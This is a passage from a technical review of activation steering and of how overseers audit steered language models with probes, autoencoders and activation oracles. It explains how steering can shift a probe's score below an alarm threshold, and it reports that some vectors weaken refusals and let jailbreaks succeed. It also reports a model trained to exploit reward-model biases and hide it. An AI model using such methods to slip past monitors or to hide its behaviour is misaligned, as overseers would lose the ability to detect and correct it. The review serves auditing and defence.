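No model raised a false alarm in its 125 clean runs in this test, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4 percent. Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 percent in a separate comparison of injection positions. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B in a similar way, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found the same contrast with a vector for pain. The pain state changed the model's behaviour, and after training the model identified the state without error. Without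 training, the model's rate of reporting the state exceeded the rate in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain detection as a problem of signal and noise. A vector v added at strength α stands out if it is large compared with how much activations ordinarily vary in that direction:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes the ordinary variation. In one dimension this is α times the length of v, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose v has length 2 and the standard deviation is 4. At α = 1 the ratio is 0.5, and a detector set to allow 1 percent false alarms would catch about 3 percent of steered runs. At α = 4 the ratio is 2 and it would catch 37 percent, and at α = 8 it would catch 95 percent. Gemma showed a similar jump, from no detection at a strength of 0.5 to 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2. Strengths aren't comparable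 between methods, but a vector that a developer keeps weak to protect accuracy could fall below such a threshold.

The trained models also rarely detect vectors that differ greatly from those in their training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the test concepts by other methods and scaled them to the same size. Gemma detected 64 to 96 percent of them when their cosine similarity to the training method's vectors was about 0.7 or more (1 means the same direction), but at most 9 percent when it was below 0.3. Nobody seems to have tested these models on a reasoning feature or on a vector that shortens solutions. The training concepts were subjects that a model might talk about, so there is little reason to assume that the models would detect either of these.

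Noticing a vector doesn't help a model resist it either. All five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering became easier to steer towards wrong factual answers. Gemma gave the steered answer 39.6 percent of the time after training, up from 14.1 percent. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce gibberish, while the trained models gave fluent wrong answers. Training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B went from complying with 1 percent of harmful requests to 23 percent.

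The loss of ability may matter even more for a model meant to solve problems. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the learned changes at 90 percent strength kept detection intact but raised accuracy only to 33.2 percent. Qwen models lost less. A developer who steers a model to answer word problems would be unlikely to accept Gemma's loss in exchange for self-report.

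### Self-report as evidence for an auditor

The developer could instead train a separate copy, rather than the deployed model, to notice steering. The auditor would then have to apply the deployed model's vector to the copy. An auditor who can do this already knows that the vector exists and has access to it, so the copy's report would add very little.

Self-report would be most useful to an outsider who can question a model but can't inspect the software that runs it. That outsider usually has to work with a model that hasn't been trained to report steering. A denial from such a model is almost no evidence that it wasn't steered, since Qwen denied any change whether or not there was one. An admission deserves some attention if the model doesn't also make it in response to control questions or strange prompts, and it would justify asking the developer for records of what was added to the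 activations. But an admission wouldn't show which vector the developer used or whether the vector had affected an answer.

An auditor with access to the activations has better evidence than the model's own report. In Ferrara's tests, the probes detected the same kind of alteration that the untrained models failed to report.

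## Reading the activations of a steered model

Ferrara's probes could detect that something had altered a model's activations. An overseer who has lost the written steps needs to know more, such as which inputs the model relied on and whether it had a plan. Four kinds of instrument might recover some of this from the activations.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
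|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from one or more layers | A score for one property | Labelled examples kept out of training |
| SAE | One activation | A list of feature values, mostly zero | Rebuilding error; steering with a feature |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in plain language | Questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few paragraphs of description | Rebuilding the activation from the text; known facts; edits that should change behaviour |

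### Scores, features and descriptions

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple method for using a linear probe, which it applies to detecting whether a model is being tested. The method computes the dot product of the probe's weights with one layer's activation at every token, averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. This takes little enough compute to do on every run.

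Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, but someone has to work out what each feature represents, and ideas that were rare in its training data may have no feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missing feature. In one experiment, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit dozens of supposed biases in reward models, which grade answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The SAE had a feature for one resulting habit, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model. It did not reliably help the agents find the cause of these habits.

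Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The software records an activation v from the model under study and gives the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At the placeholder, it adds v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

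This is the same operation as steering, with the strength set so that the added vector is as long as h. The oracles trained on about a million examples, including questions about hidden system prompts and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. One set of models hinted at a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task with instructions hidden in code, it scored 59 percent against 52. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four auditing tasks. However, an oracle that can't identify the secret word usually guesses, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that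 an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which gives an overseer no information beyond what the text already contained.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. They report the fraction of variance explained:

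FVE = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result, and a separate analysis based on SAE features supported this. An overseer could not have learned this from the model's text.

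The descriptions also contain many false statements. In tests on ordinary text, claims about the theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that it accurately describes the computation.

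Editing a description provides some causal evidence. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a model planning a rhyme, then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

### Probes compared with text monitors

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared probes with a text monitor on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint. They ran Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on each question with and without the hint. If the model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning "motivated". If it would have chosen that option anyway, they labelled it "aligned". The monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and an explanation of the hint. For two of the three kinds of hint, they excluded traces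 with words that gave the hint away.

A probe that read the activation before the model wrote any reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as the monitor did with the full trace. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, though by a smaller margin on Llama. On the harder task of picking out motivated cases before anyone knew whether the model would follow the hint, the early probe had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82.

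The early result matters most for steering because it doesn't depend on any written reasoning. But the comparison favours the probes. They were trained on labelled cases of the same kind, while the monitor was a small model without such training, and excluding open admissions removed the cases easiest to catch from text. As in Ferreira and colleagues' hint tests, a probe could also succeed by detecting only how hard the question was for the model.

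A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the reasoning it is applied. On one exam, a probe at layer 20 of Qwen identified the hinted option 99 percent of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95 percent at the end, but did little better than chance in the middle. An overseer who checked only the middle would have concluded that the activations no longer encoded the hint.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to predict whether a reasoning model will give a harmful response. Text judges read the reasoning, while probes read activations from both the prompt and the reasoning. One kind of probe used only the last token, and another pooled all the tokens by keeping the highest value in each dimension. The paper tested seven models. The table gives AUROC for four of them, with probes trained on each model's own responses.

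| Model | Best text judge | Probe, last token | Probe, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

In 3 to 12 percent of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. An overseer would most want a probe for these cases, but the pooled probes caught only about 40 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

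Chrabąszcz and colleagues also ran the probe at every token and trained a second classifier on the shape of the resulting curve, including its average, trend and volatility. This helped most on unfamiliar data. For Gemma-4-12B, the ordinary probe's AUROC on a new dataset was 0.31, so it usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. The curve classifier's AUROC was 0.80 without training on the new dataset and 0.93 with that training.

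However, a steered model that writes 53 tokens produces a short curve, and one that answers in a single token leaves only the prompt and one more position to read. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found single positions unreliable because the probe's probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

### How steering shifts a probe's score

None of these probes had to read activations that someone was steering. A linear probe computes the score s = w·h + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant. If the software adds a vector δ to h before the probe reads it, the score becomes

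w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

*RAPTOR* (2026) uses this relation to choose a steering strength that brings a probe's score to a target. Steering can therefore move a score across an overseer's alarm threshold even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on ordinary runs and 3 on runs where the model misbehaves, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an alarm sounds when a score is above 2. Let the probe's weights w be (0.6, −0.8) and the shift δ that steering causes in the activations be (0.5, 2.25). Then w·δ = 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5, so every score falls by 1.5.

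| Setting | Alarm threshold | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Steered | 2 | 31% | 0.02% |
| Steered and recalibrated | 0.5 | 84% | 2.3% |

The old alarm misses more than two thirds of the misbehaviour, but it might seem to be working better than before because it almost never sounds by mistake. Lowering the threshold by 1.5 fixes this completely. AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows because the order of the scores hasn't changed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that AUROC measures only this order and that a threshold doesn't carry over to new kinds of data. An auditor who retested only the probe's AUROC under steering would miss the failure.

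A shift of this size is realistic when the steering vector points along the probe's direction. The shift in the example is half the distance between the two groups, and the steering experiments in the same paper moved activations by up to twice that distance. A vector built for another purpose may point in a nearly unrelated direction, but it can also be very long. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports effective steering vectors for two combinations of model and task, which were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activation between the two conditions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A random vector 77 times as long as a natural change would therefore shift the score about as much as 1.2 natural changes along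 w.

Moving the threshold works if steering shifts every score by the same amount. With a fixed vector and strength, and a linear probe at the steered layer, the auditor can calculate the shift without new examples. If the probe averages over tokens, the shift is proportional to the share of tokens steered. Lowering the score of one token by 1.5 in an 83-token answer would lower the average by 1.5/83, or about 0.02, which is negligible.

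If the strength varies from run to run, a new threshold may not be enough. The rule in *RAPTOR* can lower a score only as far as a target and leaves lower scores unchanged. With a target of 0 in the example, nearly all the misbehaving runs and half the ordinary ones would end up at exactly 0, and no threshold could separate them. The auditor could still recover the original scores from a log of the strength used in each run, or by reading the activation just before the software adds the vector. The scores of nonlinear probes, such as the best ones in both comparisons with text monitors, don't shift by a constant even when the vector is fixed.

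The formula no longer applies after the steered layer. Suppose a later unit outputs x − 1 when its input x is above 1, and zero otherwise. Two runs with inputs of 0.2 and 1.5 produce 0 and 0.5. If steering adds 1 to both inputs, the outputs rise by different amounts, to 0.2 and 1.5. If it subtracts 1, both outputs are 0 and the difference between them disappears. A probe on a later layer therefore needs retraining on labelled examples from steered runs, so that it can use the differences that remain.

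The steering vector may also change direction as it passes through later layers. In models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa had trained to detect steering, successive layers gradually rotated different vectors towards a shared direction. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at layers 7 to 14 still affected probe readings at the output layer. The same paper largely corrected biased probe scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. This method can correct a distorted scale, but it can't restore the order of runs that steering has reversed.

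### Readers that use language

An auditor can't use a dot product to calculate the shift for an oracle or a verbalizer. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no ordinary prompt would produce exactly. A reader trained on ordinary activations may still work well on steered ones that are close to them. But the vectors Shih and colleagues measured suggest that steered activations can be far from ordinary ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the further steering pushes activations from their usual region, the less reliably the model's own later layers decode them, and the same may be true of an oracle.

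Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations of a steered model. When they added a vector for the belief that the model was being tested, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often, and when they subtracted it, less often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions track what the model believes. But they applied the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer read, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector. In three evaluations, subtracting the vector also made the model itself write about being tested less often, which does suggest a change in the model's state. With the vector subtracted, an overseer would get fewer warnings from both the model's text and the descriptions.

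Both kinds of reader also rescale activations to a standard length, so if steering changed only an activation's length, neither could detect the change at that layer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and it could identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An auditor could try the same with the difference between steered and unsteered activations from the same prompt. At the steered layer this difference is just the steering vector, so the difference at a later layer would reveal more about the vector's effect on the model.

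### Which activations an injection can reach

An injected vector can affect only later layers, at the same token and after it, except through the text it changes. For example, if the software adds a vector once, after layer 20 at token 50, the vector can directly affect only layers 21 and up, from token 50 onward.

| Where the auditor reads | What the injection can change there |
|---|---|
| Any layer, before token 50 | Nothing |
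| Before layer 20, token 50 | Nothing |
| Layer 20, token 50 | Exactly the added vector |
| After layer 20, token 50 | The vector and the later layers' response to it |
| Up to layer 20, after token 50 | Only the effects of different text |
| After layer 20, after token 50 | Effects of different text and of attention to the altered activations |

He et al. steered the position that produces the first token of the answer, which is where Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probe reads. On Llama-3.1-8B, the steering would not affect a probe at that position below layer 19. But Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes became more accurate with depth, so a probe at those lower layers would probably be less informative.

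When later tokens attend to altered activations, the effect may be small in practice. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by steering at paragraph breaks. He then ran 789 of the steered answers through the model again with the text fixed, once with the vector and once without. Immediately after a steered break, the probability of the next token usually changed by a factor of hundreds. Elsewhere, it changed by less than about 20 percent for 99.1 percent of tokens. This suggests that brief steering acts mainly through the words it triggers, as it appeared to with "Let" in He and colleagues' experiments. A probe's score could still shift, because a probe may respond to differences that hardly affect the next token.

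Vitenko also used a probe during steering. It predicted whether the model was about to make a useful check, and the software used this prediction to decide whether to steer. The probe fired at 12.1 percent of paragraph breaks, compared with 10 percent in unsteered text. Reading the activation before each injection therefore seems to have kept the firing rate fairly stable, though the rate alone doesn't show that the probe's predictions were still accurate.

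### Steering by editing a description

The vector in *VERS* came from an edited explanation, which makes the method unusually easy to inspect. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on the small Qwen model and applied it at 35 points in one solved competition problem, each just before the model began to doubt its work. The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next. He replaced it with a prediction that the solution would simply continue, with a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and he averaged the scaled differences into one fixed direction, N. At paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens, the software then applies

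h′ = h + α‖h‖N

On GSM8K, steering cut the text by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500, it cut the text by 31.3 percent and accuracy by 3.05 points. A prompt asking for concise solutions shortened the GSM8K text by 34.9 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, so steering offered only a modest advantage there. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points.

On the first two benchmarks, steering removed about nine in ten of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. Most such paragraphs change nothing, and in unsteered solutions only 1.8 percent of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. Vitenko tried to spare the useful ones by building the direction only from redundant checks, but that direction was almost identical to one built from useful checks. An overseer therefore can't assume that steering removes only unnecessary checks.

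The original and edited explanations might serve as an audit record, because they describe the purpose of the intervention in words that a non-specialist can understand, which a list of 2,048 numbers does not. For a single edit at a single point, the effect also matched the wording. Editing the explanation to predict doubt before an ordinary paragraph raised the share of continuations that began with doubt from 8.8 to 35.1 percent. Editing it to predict continuation just before a "Wait" lowered the share from 96.5 to 74.2 percent.

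As a record of the deployed vector, however, the explanations fall short in several ways:

- Vitenko did not save the explanations behind the vector he used. A rebuilt version was nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, but the surviving text isn't the original.
- The autoencoder's FVE was 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning, so its explanations miss most of the variation in the activations that matter here.
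- Five paraphrases of the replacement text gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Wording that means the same to a reader can specify a noticeably different intervention.
- The explanations contain inventions. One quotes a sentence that the model never wrote.

The words can also mislead an auditor about the averaged vector. Vitenko built a second direction from the same 35 points by predicting "Wait, let me double-check that." It made the answers 3 to 15 percent longer but had no clear effect on the number of doubting paragraphs, which an auditor would expect to rise. Subtracting N nearly doubled that number at low strength. The edited text also gives no sign of side effects. At full strength on competition problems, the model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts, which could defeat a monitor that looks for English words.

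The explanations are therefore best kept as a statement of what the developer intended. The record would also need the vector, its strength and the rule for when to apply it, since these determine what the model receives.

### Limits on replacing the text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A probe for reliance on hints can't show that the model used the wrong formula, but someone reading the written working in the baker example might notice a forgotten sale even if they weren't looking for that mistake.

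Natural language autoencoders come closer to that open-ended reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude suspected a test on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's text never mentioned it. But on another evaluation, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, the text revealed the suspicion more often than the autoencoder descriptions did. The researchers had described only 50 tokens from each long response and often missed the relevant passage. The choice of layer also matters, since in the audit of the modified Haiku, autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the reward-model idea behind them.

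They sampled because describing activations takes a lot of compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, more than twice the 215 tokens that steering saved Llama-3.3-70B on an average word problem. Training also takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Vitenko tried to avoid repeating the training by reading larger Qwen models with the autoencoder he had trained on the small one. The explanations mostly described the text and only weakly reflected what was specific to the larger model.

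The wording of a question to an oracle can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their trained oracles' scores by 10 percent, and that the oracles gave confident explanations that were made up. A fluent answer about a steered model is therefore a hypothesis to test by other means. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that training pressure can also weaken monitors that read activations.

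All of these instruments require access to the model's internals, so an outsider who can only question the model can't use them. A developer who kept only the text can recompute the activations by running that text through the model again, as Vitenko did, but only if they know exactly which vector the software added and where.

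## How to audit a steered system

An audit has to begin with record keeping, because recomputing the activations of a past run requires an exact record of the steering. Nobody seems to have published a complete audit of a steered reasoning system. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested separately with steps that have only been proposed.

| Step | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|
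| Record the vector and keep runs replayable | Proposed; one study has replayed steered answers with and without the vector |
| Run the same questions under two prompts, with steering off and on | Tested for accuracy and length |
| Run a monitor on all four sets of answers | Proposed; two studies compared steered and unsteered runs, using vectors built for other purposes |
| Edit or cut the working to see whether the answer changes | Tested without steering |
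| Recalibrate probes on steered runs | Proposed |
| Test safety behaviour outside the vector's task | Tested on vectors for traits such as self-awareness |
| Require full written reasoning when stakes are high | Proposed |

### The vector as part of the system

Two deployments with identical weights can behave very differently if the software steers only one of them. In one example from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4 percent of harmful requests without steering and 42 percent with a vector for self-awareness. A safety test of the bare weights would have reported the 4 percent. The auditor should therefore test the configuration that users get, and the developer should keep a versioned record of the vector, as they would for the weights. The record needs:

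- the vector itself, or the SAE and feature number, with the layer and strength
- the token positions where it acts
- the data and method behind it
- any condition that switches it on, and whether that condition held in each run
- the versions of the weights, prompt template and software that it runs with

An auditor needs to know the conditions under which steering is applied, because some software steers only part of an answer. Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, acts only at uncertain steps, so two similar questions may get different amounts of steering. If a developer used steering to produce training data, as Du and colleagues did, the record of that steering should be kept with the weights of the model trained on the data.

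Storing every activation would be impractical. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each, or about 1.3 megabytes per token. The exact tokens and the vector's version serve the same purpose and take up far less space. Asking the model to answer again is a poor substitute for these records because a second run may produce different text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed model gives slightly different probabilities for identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing.

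### Four sets of answers

The main comparison has four arms. The auditor gives the model the same questions under a direct prompt and a reasoning prompt, each with steering off and on, and records accuracy, response length and how often a monitor detects a chosen behaviour. He and colleagues measured accuracy and length but ran no monitor, so these detection rates are invented:

| | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
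|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 30% | 80% |
| Steering on | 60% | 78% |

Detection here would fall by 20 points if a developer replaced the reasoning prompt with steering, but rise by 30 if they added steering to a direct prompt. The right-hand column shows that the vector does little harm when the model still reasons at length, so most of the 20-point loss probably comes from removing the written reasoning.

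Detection rates are comparable only if the monitor raises false alarms equally often in every arm. The auditor therefore needs to collect harmless runs from each arm and set that arm's threshold so that, for example, 5 percent of them trigger an alarm. A hundred harmless runs give only a rough setting, because five alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent. With 20 alarms in 400 runs, the range narrows to about 3 to 8 percent.

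To learn which runs the monitor should flag, the auditor can ask each question with and without a cue, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. The runs to flag are those in which the model gives the endorsed answer with the cue but answers the same question correctly without it.

A badly chosen set of cases can completely hide the loss of written reasoning. When Li and colleagues tested a monitor on cues that endorsed a wrong answer, it classified all 22 cases correctly. But the monitor had the answer key, and every influenced answer was wrong while every control answer was right, so a rule that checked only the answer also scored 22 out of 22. On such a test, a steered model could stop writing out its reasoning and the detection rate wouldn't change. The auditor should withhold the answer key from the monitor, include controls where the model gives the endorsed wrong answer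 even without the cue, and report how well a monitor does when it sees only the answer.

### The number of cases

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a fall in the detection rate from 80 to 60 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of finding a real fall (the test's power), each arm needs

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

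cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. Here p̄ is 0.7, so

n = [1.96·√0.42 + 0.84·√0.40]² / 0.2² ≈ 81.1

which rounds up to 82 cases per arm. A fall from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290. With 20 cases per arm, roughly what Duzan and Cooper Stickland had in their steering test, the chance of detecting the 20-point fall is only about 28 percent.

These are cases where the cue changed the answer, which doesn't happen on most questions. In Li and colleagues' study, it happened on 48 of 398. At the same rate, getting 82 cases would take about 680 questions per arm, and more if steering made the model less responsive to the cue. Asking the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases.

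Using the same questions in every arm can reduce the number needed. If the monitor's verdict differed between two arms on only 30 percent of questions, a paired test would need about 57. But a question is usable only if the cue changes the answer in both arms. The auditor should also choose the main comparison in advance, since four arms allow six comparisons and each one tested adds to the risk of a false positive.

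### Editing the remaining text

A monitor may read the remaining text correctly even though the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose the steered model solves the baker problem with "72 − 45 = 27, and 27 / 3 = 9". The auditor can change both 27s to 30, remove the final 9 and let the model continue. If it writes 10, the answer depends on the text. If it still writes 9, the model either computed the result elsewhere or corrected the error. The auditor can also cut the text after the first equation and require an immediate answer. A correct answer would suggest that the model didn't need to write out the division.

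Davies and Bearman recommend several such tests because written reasoning can mislead in different ways. Cues help detect reasoning the model made up to justify an answer it had already chosen. Edits and cuts help detect text that gives the model room to compute but doesn't describe the computation. Paraphrasing helps detect hidden meaning, since rewording an honest solution shouldn't reduce accuracy. A steered trace of two equations contains little to paraphrase, so edits are more useful there.

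The software must apply the vector at the same positions when the model processes the edited text, or the auditor will be testing a different system. This applies even to a vector that acts only on the first token, because later tokens can still attend to the altered activation.

### Side effects on safety behaviour

A steering vector that improves arithmetic might also change how a model responds to harmful requests, and an arithmetic test would not show it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for various traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, alone and with two simple jailbreaks, one of which forbids the model to refuse or apologise. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of successful attacks by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, some vectors raised that share by as much as 57 points and others lowered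 it by as much as 50.

A trait's name poorly predicted its vector's effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AIs made models safer. The vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, was a better predictor. In every model except the smallest, this similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each 0.1 drop in similarity raised attack success by about 19 points per unit of steering strength.

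An auditor can calculate this similarity before running any attacks and use it for screening, but it can't replace the attacks. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, and none was meant to start or shorten reasoning.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) found similar harm from vectors with practical purposes, such as making a model more compliant or making it write in JSON, a data format. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded up to 99 percent of the time on the steered models. The vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely. He and colleagues' feature is worth testing for the same effect, because it pushes the first token of the answer towards "Let", where a refusal would often have "I". Nobody seems to have checked whether it makes refusals less common.

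It may be possible to remove the harmful part of a vector. Subtracting its component along the refusal direction is the obvious method, but models have several directions that affect refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learned a direction r to remove:

v* = v − (r·v)r

Training optimized r to restore refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much it could weaken the intended effect or increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over traits and attacks, with the worst case in brackets.

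| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

An auditor who looked only at the averages would be reassured too easily. Llama's average with the original vector is 12.5 percent, but its worst case is above 50. The repaired vector isn't neutral either, since it makes the Qwen models refuse more attacks than they do without steering. Li and Kasneci tested the repair only on self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, so a developer who used it on a reasoning vector would have to measure that vector's accuracy again.

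Refusal is only one behaviour to check. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) provide 18 datasets that an auditor can use to test for bias, made-up facts, flattery, moral judgment, political views and other behaviours. They steered three small models to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less bias, and measured what else changed. Steering against made-up facts moved the models' political views by up to 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. Some measures of social behaviour, a category that includes flattery, worsened by up to 76 percent.

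One way to summarise the side effects of steering is to take the root mean square of the score changes on all the datasets it did not target. If three scores stay level and a fourth falls by 40 points, the summary is √(40² / 4) = 20 points, which hides both the size of the fall and its direction. An auditor should therefore read the results for each dataset.

Steering can shift the scores of probes used for monitoring, so each probe needs a new threshold or retraining on steered runs. Training the deployed model to report steering could make it less safe. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested a vector for harmful compliance on Qwen. At the highest strength they tried, the model trained to report steering complied with 49 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13 percent for the model without that training.

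### Full reasoning when stakes are high

For decisions where a hidden error or motive would be costly, the developer can switch steering off, require full written reasoning and hold any action until the monitor has read it. This need not cost much. If 5 percent of requests to the steered Llama-3.3-70B counted as high-stakes, the average response to word problems like He and colleagues' would be

0.95 × 53 + 0.05 × 268 ≈ 64 tokens

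which is still 76 percent below the 268 tokens of the reasoning prompt. It is safer to base the rule on what the system is about to do, such as sending money or changing code, than on the model's own judgment of the stakes.

The reasoning has to come before the answer. If a steered model writes "9" and someone then asks how it got there, it only needs to find steps that lead to 9. It would probably write the same three calculations whether it had worked through them or guessed. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, because the model wrote it later. A reader can still follow the arithmetic to check the answer, but the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached it. OpenAI got useful information from follow-up questions, but its models could refer to their original reasoning.

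### What the evidence supports

An audit produces several kinds of evidence, and it is easy to treat one as proof of another. Li and colleagues, the group that studied DeepSeek's reasoning about security flaws, separate four properties:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an overseer see the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation? | Probes, and interventions that change the output |
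| Mechanistic localisability | Does the behaviour come from a compact part of the model? | Interventions there with predictable effects |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Better results than a baseline on new cases |

In the security study, there was some evidence that the model used what its text described, but the monitor, a jury of language models that had the reference answers, did badly. It graded 42 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses correctly, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53 percent. Across three models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two people who graded the same analyses agreed moderately well, which suggests the task was feasible. However, Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the monitor had got wrong, so its accuracy on ordinary cases is probably higher.

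The professor study had the opposite result. The monitor got all 22 cases right, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism failed. In each attempt, the researchers copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it, to see whether the original answer returned. No location worked reliably for the influenced cases in particular.

Steering makes localisation look easier than it is. An auditor knows exactly where the vector enters the model and can switch it off to show that it causes the change in accuracy, but this test doesn't explain how the later layers use the vector to produce a correct answer.

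Li and colleagues want each claim about oversight to include a short statement listing the links it depends on. The links run from the model's computation to its text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. Each link is supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is "licensed" if every link it needs is supported, "conditionally licensed" if some are only assumed, and "not licensed" if any is unsupported. In their example, a university could use the monitor in cases like those tested to flag answers swayed by an authority, but it could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

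For the steered Llama-3.3-70B, all three links are still assumptions. A claim that its short solutions allow good oversight would therefore be labelled conditionally licensed, but so would a claim with two tested links and one untested. An auditor should therefore report the individual links as well as the label. The template also has no entry for changes to activations at run time, so the auditor should record the steering vector's version with the description of the model.

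### Safety cases

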